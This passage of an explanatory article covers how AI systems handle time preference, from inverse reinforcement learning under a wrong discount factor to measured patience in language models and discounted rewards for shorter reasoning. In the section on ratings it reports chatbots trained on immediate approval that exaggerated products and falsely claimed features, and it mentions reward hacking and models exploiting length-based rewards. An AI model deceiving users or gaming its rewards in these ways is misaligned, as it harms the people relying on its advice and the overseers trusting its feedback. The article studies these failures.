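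With this remedy, the most patient person's preferences gradually come to dominate. Suppose Alice discounts the future at 5 percent a year and Bob at 0.1 percent, and both start with the same weight.

| Year | Alice's share of the total weight | The AI's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.55% |
| 50 | 7.9% | 0.49% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.14% |

At the start, Alice has little reason to object, because she cares little about what happens in fifty years. By then, though, she or her children may find that the AI gives them almost no weight. Pitis also suggests historical discounting, which gives up some time consistency to treat generations more fairly. The defender's AI goes further by resetting the weights for each generation, so in 2100 it would serve mainly the people alive then. But the more often an AI resets the weights, the more it risks behaving like the robot that never starts on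 the garden.

The conflict would disappear if everyone had the same discount rate. Pitis raises the possibility of an objective time preference that the AI could apply to everyone in place of their own. Temporal neutrality, a discount rate of zero, would be one. The AI would then combine the preferences people ought to have, and Alice, who wants to be entertained today, might not recognise them as hers.

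## Learning preferences when people's discounting is misjudged

Designers can have an AI infer from people's behaviour what they want and how soon they want it, instead of choosing one discount rate for everyone. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that explains a person's observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

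Preferences about longer delays are harder to learn this way. To work out what people value, the learning program has to assume something about how they discount. In the worst case, even a tiny mistake in that assumption makes the learned reward function useless.

### Working backwards from choices

The learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person's choices follow from their rewards. The simplest model says that people always choose the best option. A more common one, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to

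e^(βQ)

Q is the value of the action, including everything that follows from it if the person chooses well afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β = 1 and two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 and sees someone choose one of two options 73 percent of the time can therefore infer that that option is worth 1 more to them than the other.

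This gives the learner only the difference between the two values. It still has to split each value into an immediate reward and a discounted future value, which it can do in many ways. Potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, changes the rewards without changing any choice, so a learner that knows the right discount factor can recover the rewards only up to such changes. This ambiguity is harmless if the AI uses the rewards with the same discount factor in the same environment.

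Choices in a single environment may not reveal the discount factor at all. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always explain a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. With these rewards, the value of the future is zero whatever the person does now. The discount factor then makes no difference, so 0.5 fits the behaviour as well as 0.999. Economists who estimate such models often assume a discount factor instead of estimating it.

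A reward function that fits perfectly can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 adds 90 to the reward for taking the coast road, which leads to a harbour, and subtracts 100 from the reward for every action at the harbour. No choice changes, because the 100 lost one step later is discounted to 90 and cancels the gain. If a landslide then diverts the coast road to a village, drivers on it still get the extra 90 but never lose the 100. An AI with this reward function might recommend the coast road to people who have no reason to visit the village.

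### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that if a learner assumes any discount factor other than the person's real one, the reward function it learns is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. They explain the result with an environment of three states, in which a person can go from the start to the end either directly or through a middle state.

Suppose the straight route earns the person 10. The detour earns 11 on the first step and 0 on the second, so the person takes the detour, which is ahead by 1. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90, while the person's is really 0.91. At 0.90, the learner can add 180 to the first step of the detour and subtract 200 from the second without changing the detour's value:

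| Rewards on the detour | Value at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 11, then 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 191, then −200 | 191 − 180 = 11 | 191 − 182 = 9 |

The learner can't tell the two rows apart, because both predict that the person takes the detour. If it picks the second row and the AI also plans with 0.90, the AI still takes the detour and nobody notices a problem. But if the designers later discover that the person's discount factor is 0.91 and correct the AI's to match, the detour's value falls to 9 and the AI goes straight, which is a worse choice.

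The theorem applies to any environment in which actions affect what happens next, and to people who always choose the best option as well as Boltzmann-rational people. It rules out any guarantee that the learned reward function is within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so any weaker guarantee would be almost useless.

Misjudging how reliably people choose is much less serious than misjudging their discounting. Assuming the wrong value of β, which measures this reliability, multiplies all the learned rewards by the same number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But a mistake about the effects of people's actions can do as much damage as a wrong discount factor. For example, a learner that leaves out a hazard rate of 1 percent per step will attribute the person's caution to a difference in rewards.

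Skalse and Abate also show that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the rewards. Suppose that the straight route earns 0, and the detour earns either 180.001 or 179.999 on the first step and then −200. At γ = 0.90, the detour is worth 0.001 in the first case and −0.001 in the second, so the two reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders. With β = 1, the person takes the detour 50.025 percent of the time in the first case and 49.975 percent in the second, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of observations. Choosing the wrong route would hardly matter to the person, but STARC doesn't reflect this, because it removes the scale of the rewards before comparing them.

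### How worrying the theorem is

The result describes the worst case, since a single pair of reward functions that the learner might confuse rules out a guarantee, even if the learner would get nearly all others right. In the example, reversing the choice required moving 200 units of reward to overturn a lead of 1. If the two discount factors differed by only 0.001, it would take 2,000 units to change the detour's value by the same amount.

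Designers might therefore rule out implausible rewards. If they knew that no reward in the example was above 20 or below −20, the learner could add at most 9 to the first step and subtract 10 from the second. At γ = 0.91 this lowers the value of the detour by only 0.1, so the AI still takes it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may weaken their result, but they warn that the true reward function has to be among those that remain. These limits would exclude it if someone were willing to endure a step worth −200 for the sake of what comes before or after it.

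Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. With this assumption, researchers can work out all the other rewards if they also know the discount factor and what each action leads to. But if the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, so researchers can't detect the error from the fit.

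Restrictions of this kind can also reveal the discount factor. Suppose that installing a machine takes the same effort in two towns, but brings a benefit of 100 after one year in the first town and no benefit in the second. If people's choices imply that installing it is worth 90 more to them in the first town, their discount factor is 0.9 per year. The designers can infer this only if they already know that the effort is equal and the benefit is 100.

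Some predictions don't depend on which of the equivalent reward functions the learner picks. At γ = 0.90, both rows of the table predict that the person in the example would stop taking the detour if offered an extra 2 for going straight. Designers can therefore learn enough to predict how a person will respond to a small payment without learning enough to plan for that person at another discount factor.

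### People who don't carry out their plans

So far the person has discounted exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025) study people whose discounting makes them time inconsistent, and distinguish three ways such a person might behave. In the gym example, the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. An agent with k = 1 likes the full plan at the start but no longer wants to exercise once it has the membership.

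| Type of agent | How it deals with its changing preferences | What it does | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that was best at the start | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at each step and expects to follow it | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts what it will do later and allows for it | Goes home at once | 0 |

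All three agents have the same rewards and the same discount function, but a learner that assumes exponential discounting would draw different conclusions about each. The resolute agent looks like an exponential discounter with a discount factor of at least 0.59. The sophisticated agent looks like someone who doesn't think the gym is worth the effort, even though it would commit to going if it could.

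The naive agent's behavior is the hardest for the learner to explain. With these rewards, no exponential discounter buys a membership and then goes home, because going home at once is always better. The learner could treat the purchase as a mistake or infer different rewards. An agent with γ = 0.5 that gets a reward of 1 for buying the membership would act the same way as the naive agent. An AI that accepted this explanation might buy the person a second membership instead of giving them the help they needed to get to the gym.

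Suppose the designers avoid this error and know both the person's type and their exact discount function. They may also want to know what the person would choose if he or she were more patient, perhaps because the designers regard hyperbolic discounting as a weakness. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner generally can't infer this from the person's behaviour, however much of it the learner sees.

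In the detour example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.5. The learner can add 2.5 to the first step of the detour and subtract 5 from the second, and the detour will still be worth 11 to this person. But an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would value the changed detour at 13.5 − 4.5 = 9, and would go straight. Changes of at most 5 units were enough here because 0.5 and 0.9 are much further apart than 0.90 and 0.91, so designers can't dismiss this problem by ruling out enormous rewards.

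The result holds for all three types in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the two discount functions give the next step the same weight relative to the present. The paper doesn't establish which type describes people best, and it doesn't cover tasks that go on forever, in which hyperbolic discounting can give infinite totals.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

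A program can learn people's preferences without assuming that they plan well. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built one that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting at the same time. The program includes many hypothetical people, who differ in how much they like each option, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how often they make random mistakes, and whether they are naive or sophisticated or don't discount at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each one is to match the real person, given the observed choices.

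The test case is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so food can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards. In one scene, a person takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

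Suppose k = 1, and doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 4 on arrival and 8 a step later. Five steps from the doughnuts and seven from the café, the doughnuts have a discounted value of 10/6 − 4/7 = 1.10 and the café 4/8 + 8/9 = 1.39, so a naive person sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 − 4/2 = 8 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.33, so the person eats doughnuts instead.

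From the first scene, the program infers that the person either acts almost at random or is naive. If the person is naive, the café must have the higher utility, since otherwise they wouldn't have set off towards it. But its utility can't be much higher, or they wouldn't have given in. If the noodle shop is closed, the person in the second scene could also have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

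In a set of three scenes, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A learning program that ignores time inconsistency would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts and count the café visit as a random mistake. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and a higher probability when its starting assumptions made random behaviour less likely. Since 0.59 is only slightly better than even, the main benefit is that the program doesn't assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

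The researchers also asked 120 people, who had already seen the character go to the café twice, to judge explanations for the first two scenes. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation in the first scene and avoiding it in the second, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. The program's inferences about simple scenes are therefore much like people's. But the characters were invented, so the experiment couldn't show whether the program or the judges would correctly infer a real person's preferences.

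*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that such methods assume the person behaves the same way throughout. But people learn from experience. Someone who stops buying doughnuts may have become better at resisting them or discovered that they don't like them.

### Learning from several people at once

Observing people with different discount factors can help a learner choose between sets of rewards that would both explain one person's behavior. In the detour example, a person with a discount factor of 0.90 takes the detour whether its rewards are 11 and 0 or 191 and −200. A second person with the same rewards and a factor of 0.91 would take it only if the rewards were 11 and 0. If both people take the detour, the learner can rule out 191 and −200.

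That works if the learner knows both discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the harder problem in which several experts share one reward function and the learner has to infer the discount factors too. Doctors who all want a patient to recover, but take the patient off a ventilator at different times, might be an example. If the experts choose somewhat randomly, each additional expert adds one equation for every action in every situation, but only one unknown value per situation and a discount factor. With enough experts, only a few sets of discount factors can satisfy all the equations.

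The researchers tested this in three small simulated environments with three experts each, trying discount factors at intervals of 0.01. A reward function fitted the experts' behaviour exactly only when the discount factors were the true ones. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors fitted, each with its own reward function, and about 40 percent of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. Adding a third expert can therefore reveal wrong discount factors that might go unnoticed with two.

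The exact result assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. In practice, the method matches behaviour only approximately, which lets in more wrong answers. A second method, for experts who always choose the best action, put the discount factors in the right order but didn't recover their exact values. Both methods also assume exponential discounting and a single reward function for everyone. If two doctors differ in what they want as well as in how patient they are, the learner may mistake a difference in values for a difference in patience. Yao and colleagues leave that case for later work.

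The reverse task, learning how a person discounts when the rewards are already known, is easier. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed a method that does this from sequences of decisions and is not limited to exponential discounting. But designers can't use it to learn what people value, which is usually their goal.

### Learning from comparisons

Many developers ask people which of two results they prefer instead of watching what they do. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method that learns a reward function from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, and developers later adapted the approach to language models. The 2017 method adds up the rewards in each clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen within a clip.

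Suppose a robot reaches its goal at step 2 in one clip and at step 9 in another, and a person prefers the first clip because they are impatient. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a goal worth 1, the clips are worth 0.81 and 0.39 to them. A learner that doesn't discount would give both clips the same total if only reaching the goal earned a reward. To explain the preference, it might add a penalty of 0.06 for each step before the goal, which reproduces the 0.42 difference between the clips.

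The learner has misread the person's impatience as a fixed penalty for each step. Delay can reduce the goal's value to the person by at most 1, its full value, but a penalty of 0.06 per step adds up to 6 over a hundred steps. An AI with the learned reward function would therefore give up on distant goals that the person still wants, even though it doesn't discount at all.

### What behaviour can't settle

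Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general objection in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They asked whether a learner could infer from a person's behaviour alone both what the person wants and how their choices fall short of it.

Someone who smokes every day may enjoy smoking and choose well, may hate smoking and always choose the option they like least, or may have no preference and act purely from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing the smoker for longer won't show which is right. Similarly, we can fit the choices of the person who takes the detour perfectly by reversing the sign of every reward and assuming that they always pick the worst option.

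Armstrong and Mindermann argue that looking for the simplest combination of preferences and planning doesn't help the learner find the true one either, because absurd combinations are about as simple as any others. The rule "always choose the worst" is no more complicated than "always choose the best", and both are much simpler than a realistic account of human planning, with its temptations and false beliefs.

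To learn more about what people value, designers have to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Evans and colleagues assume that people mostly pursue what they value and go wrong only in a few ways, such as discounting hyperbolically or holding false beliefs. This rules out the possibility that someone always chooses the worst option. If the smoker also says they wish they could quit, designers can treat this as evidence about the smoker's values only if they assume that such statements are more reliable than daily behaviour.

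These assumptions are reasonable, and people make them about each other all the time. The objection shows that a learner's conclusions about bias can't be better than its assumptions about what counts as a bias, not that learning preferences is hopeless. From the same choices, an AI will conclude that people are really patient if its designers classify all discounting as a mistake, or that people really care very little about their own old age if the designers classify none of it as a mistake.

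### Ratings given before the results are in

Even a rater who doesn't discount the future can reward bad advice if they rate it before its consequences appear. They have to predict those consequences, and the AI they are rating may influence their prediction.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products because only the chatbot could see their features. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1.

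The researchers first trained chatbots in the usual way, on ratings given at the end of the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' purchases fell below zero. The chatbots had learned to exaggerate the products' good points and hide their faults. One told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the customer decides to do and how it turns out, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcomes.

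During training, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and generated the ratings. The researchers then tested two versions of the smaller Llama 3 8B model with 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the people used each version. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to do, and again after the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the purchase.

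| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were almost equally happy with both chatbots. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second one, although the first left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. With the first chatbot, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the real value of their decisions.

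The improvement partly carried over to other tasks. On a benchmark's tests of whether a model makes things up, the original Llama model had an average accuracy of 0.44. This was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings in the shopping task and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. In the study with real people, participants chose from a few fixed questions and received answers that the researchers had generated in advance, so the study doesn't show how well the chatbots would do in free conversation.

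These results seem to conflict with the MONA experiments, in which multi-step reward hacking could return when the overseer's approval depended on how the AI's actions had turned out. But judging advice and judging its results protect against different failures. If overseers judge the advice, the AI has a reason to make it sound good. Judging the results protects against this, but gives the AI a reason to tamper with them. Simulated results are harder to tamper with than real ones, but only if the designers keep the AI's claims out of the simulation.

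Simulated hindsight also covers only a limited period. A customer can tell at once whether a television has 8K resolution, but a student may need years to find out whether a course was worthwhile. If the simulation stops after a year, nothing that happens later counts in the AI's feedback, as if its discount factor dropped to zero on that date. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over a long time. A longer simulation would include more of them, but the evaluator would then have to weigh a good first year against a bad tenth year, and their impatience would again affect what the AI learns.

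## Time preferences measured in language models

In those experiments, a language model also rated the chatbots during training, so it could pass on any time preferences it had learned in its own training. Researchers have tried to measure these preferences by asking models to choose between money now and money later. On standard tests, models usually look more patient than people, but a small model can look patient in one test and extremely impatient in another. These tests also don't show whether a model has a preference about when it finishes its own work.

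### Money now or money later

In 2025 researchers asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fitted the answers of more capable models better.

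The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so this finding doesn't cover them. The shape of the curve also doesn't show how patient a model is. With a hyperbolic curve, $100 in five years is worth $1.64 today if k is 1 per month, but $62.50 if k is 0.01 per month.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured how patient models are when they choose for someone else. The prompt asked the model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers put each question to each model twenty times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. They then looked for the annual interest rate, between 0 and 20 percent, that best fitted the choices. The reliability score for this fit is 1 if the model always switches to the later sum exactly where the rate implies, and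 about 0.5 if it chooses at random.

| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |

The sixteen models came out between May 2024 and November 2025. Their rates ranged from 3.8 to 11.4 percent and their reliability from 0.75 to 0.98, with newer models tending to be more reliable. Giving the user one of 36 names in the prompt made no significant difference. All the rates are far below the average of 33 percent a year that the 2022 meta-analysis estimated for people. The method couldn't have produced a rate above 20 percent, but no model came near that limit.

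These rates are close to what a user might earn by saving or investing, so a model could give such answers just by advising the user well, without any time preference of its own. When the prompt stated an interest rate to use, the fifteen models given this test made the correct choice for that rate at least 94 percent of the time. The rates in the table may therefore be defaults that models use when the prompt doesn't specify what the user wants.

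### A questionnaire made for people

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists have used to compare heroin users with other people. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The discount rate k is per day, so $100 in 30 days is worth $100/(1 + 30k) today.

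| Who answered | k per day | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

When the models had no assigned role, their k was one-eighth to one-fifth that of the human controls. But the questionnaire and EconEvals give different estimates of how patient the models are. At any of the rates that Fish and colleagues found, $100 in 30 days is worth more than $99 today, whereas at the questionnaire's estimate of k for Claude, it is worth $95. The questionnaire has so few items that it can estimate k only roughly.

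Rios-Sialer and colleagues then ran a finer test on the two Qwen models, which are small open models from Alibaba. They varied the later sum, up to twenty times the immediate one, to find where each model switched its answer. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 items, and its switching points implied a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. $100 in 30 days is worth $65 now at the median k and $30 at the mean. The model therefore looks more patient than people in the standard questionnaire but less patient in the finer test.

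When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it switched on only 10 items. On one of the others, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money would be available immediately. In the role of a heroin user, its reasoning favored $14 today over $280 in 19 days, but it chose the later payment. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, which no discount factor below 1 can represent, and wrote that waiting might help with impulse control.

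### Other models, other wordings

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a different problem with Qwen3-4B, which needed less extra money to wait when the delay was longer. They varied the delay and the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the earlier one, and estimated how likely the model was to wait. Qwen3-8B needed more extra money for longer delays, as people do, though it hardly discounted the later sum when the delay was short.

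Tak and colleagues also tested whether models met von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Models met them more often when they reasoned before answering, so the researchers estimated preferences only for models that reasoned. Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering and still produced the backwards result about delay. Reasoning can therefore make a model's choices more consistent overall while leaving its time preferences odd.

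In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can change a model's patience. They gave twelve models a list of eight choices between small sums a few weeks apart and asked where on the list each would first choose to wait. They instructed the models to be future-oriented in one version of the prompt and present-oriented in another. The implied discount factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two versions.

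Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to this maximum. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. When a question was repeated, some models gave the same answer every time, while others gave scattered answers. The two models that followed the instructions also became less patient when asked to imagine a disaster, and more patient in the role of a finance minister. The user's country did not affect the answers of any of the twelve models.

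Mazyaki and colleagues asked for only a single number. A model that couldn't reason before answering had to compare eight pairs of payments in one step, so some of the failures may reflect poor arithmetic rather than fixed preferences. The result for the models that did respond is useful to designers, because an assistant should be able to adopt its user's attitude to time. But it also means no single measurement gives the model's own discount rate, if it has one.

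### Payments that arrive too late

A patient model can still choose badly if it ignores a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most of the prompts also stated a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the researchers counted choosing it as coherent.

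Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the small Qwen model that answers without reasoning first, chose the payment that would arrive too late 47 to 53 percent of the time. It was mostly choosing whichever option was listed first rather than guessing at random. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment again in at most 6 percent of cases. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the ten-year payment 82 percent of the time with a two-year deadline and 92 percent with a five-year deadline.

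The leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, made the coherent choice 95 to 100 percent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models follow a crude rule of taking the smaller sum whenever the deadline is less than ten years away, but a model that reasoned perfectly would make the same choices, because the larger sum arrives in exactly ten years. Moving the larger payment to year seven would show which explanation is right. The choices of two smaller Claude models depended on the order of the options when the deadline was twenty or fifty years away, which is better evidence of a crude rule.

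The order of the options also affects what models choose when there is no deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum every time when that option came second but only 23 percent of the time when it came first, so its overall rate of 62 percent is weak evidence of patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the later sum 94 and 88 percent of the time, and order affected their choices much less. If every additional dollar is worth the same, preferring $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months requires a discount rate below about 17 percent a year. As expected, GPT-5.4 chose the later sum more often when it was larger, taking $100,000 in 62.5 percent of cases and $300,000 or $500,000 every time.

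The researchers also changed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's preference without changing the prompt. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, then pushed the activity along it. At one strength, this raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, but pushing slightly harder made the model's writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies this kind of steering to advice about money that was not used to find the direction. Its questions keep the ratio between the two sums fixed while changing the dollar amounts, so that a reaction to large numbers isn't mistaken for patience.

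### What stated choices leave out

A model's choice between an earlier and a later payment can reflect the interest a user could earn, the way people write about such choices, or a guess about what this user wants. Human discount rates reflect risk and need as well as impatience, so a model that imitates human answers will reflect all three. Researchers could separate some of these influences by telling the model that the user can't invest, that either payment is certain, and that the user will be equally well off at both dates. If the model then stops discounting, its earlier discounting was probably only a response to those circumstances.

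Even a perfect measurement of how a model chooses between earlier and later payments wouldn't show whether it has completion-time indifference, because the model receives neither payment and its choice doesn't affect when its own work ends. It could advise a user to take $100 today instead of a larger payment later, and then spend ten hours on a job that needed only one. To learn whether a model is indifferent to completion time, one has to look at its training and its behavior on tasks.

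### Why models reason at length

Developers often train models to solve mathematics and programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A correct answer receives the same reward after 100 tokens as after 10,000. Because the reward is not discounted for delay, it gives the model no reason to be brief. If longer reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer even slightly, it raises the expected reward, however many tokens it takes.

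Training of this kind improves accuracy but can lengthen answers. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that some advanced models write far more than necessary even when asked for 2 + 3. It adds that reward models trained on human ratings often have a slight bias towards longer answers, which training amplifies, making models much wordier.

A training method can also encourage longer answers by spreading the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Wrong answers could therefore grow longer without any gain in accuracy. Spreading the reward for correct answers in the same way favours short ones, because each token gets a larger share.

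### Discounting the reward for a correct answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give the model a reason to finish sooner by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning. When γ is close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers. As γ approaches 1, length matters less compared with accuracy, but it still decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is best at every discount factor close enough to 1, has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

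The problem determines how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. Suppose one way of reasoning takes 200 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time, and another takes 1,000 tokens and is right 92 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9999, their discounted values are 0.882 and 0.832, so the model learns the shorter, less accurate one. With γ = 0.99999, the values are 0.898 and 0.911, so it learns the longer, more accurate one.

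The researchers trained four fairly small models with and without discounting and tested them on mathematics problems. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without → with discounting | Average tokens without → with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.06% → 91.07% | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% → 81.07% | 125 → 109 |
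| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% → 64.55% | 491 → 385 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46% → 29.85% | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% → 35.67% | 1,060 → 708 |

On GSM8K, answers became 22 percent shorter for Qwen and 13 percent shorter for Llama with almost no change in accuracy, so a large part of the reasoning was unnecessary for these problems. The researchers chose the discount factor for each model that gave the shortest answers while keeping accuracy on the training problems, so the results show what careful tuning can achieve. In a separate experiment, lower discount factors shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

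Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also limited how fast the model could change during training, since otherwise it might learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

### Other ways to shorten reasoning

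Developers can instead subtract a fixed amount for each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then learn to stop before it has solved the problem. If the penalty is 0.001 per token and a problem needs 2,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model does better by giving up at once. With discounting at γ = 0.999, the reward for the same answer is 0.135. After 10,000 tokens it would be only 0.00005, so a discounted reward can also fail to teach a model to solve long problems. Discounting also doesn't give the model a reason to shorten failed attempts, since the reward for a wrong answer is zero at any length.

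*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that a model trained with a low discount factor on the reward for correctness switched between approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that didn't seem to lead straight to the answer. With enough training, the model also learned to exploit rewards that depend on length, though a penalty for repetition reduced the problem.

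Other methods let the right length depend on the question. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) allows more tokens for harder questions and fewer for easy ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to meet a length stated in the prompt. Another method it describes gives less reward for longer correct answers but more for longer wrong ones, to encourage a thorough search on difficult problems. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* proposes training one model with several discount factors, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible" or "Take as much time as needed", so that users could choose how impatient the model should be.

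All these methods train a model to use fewer tokens, which is different from training it to save time. A model that starts a slow program and waits an hour for the result may use only a few tokens, so its training would barely penalize the delay, even if the user was waiting too.

### Whether agents know how much time has passed

An agent can act on a preference about hours or days only if it can tell how many have passed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a language model observes tokens and has no direct sense of elapsed time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could estimate the time from the number of tokens it has written if it knew its own speed. But some providers now run the same model at several speeds, which makes such estimates unreliable.

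Models also overlook time that passes between a user's messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studies whether agents look information up again once it may be out of date, and finds that their decisions often don't match people's sense of how much time has passed. The agents made such mistakes even when they had timestamps.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three recent models as agents on 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. They told each agent to work on a task for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They ran every task with three periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

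| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
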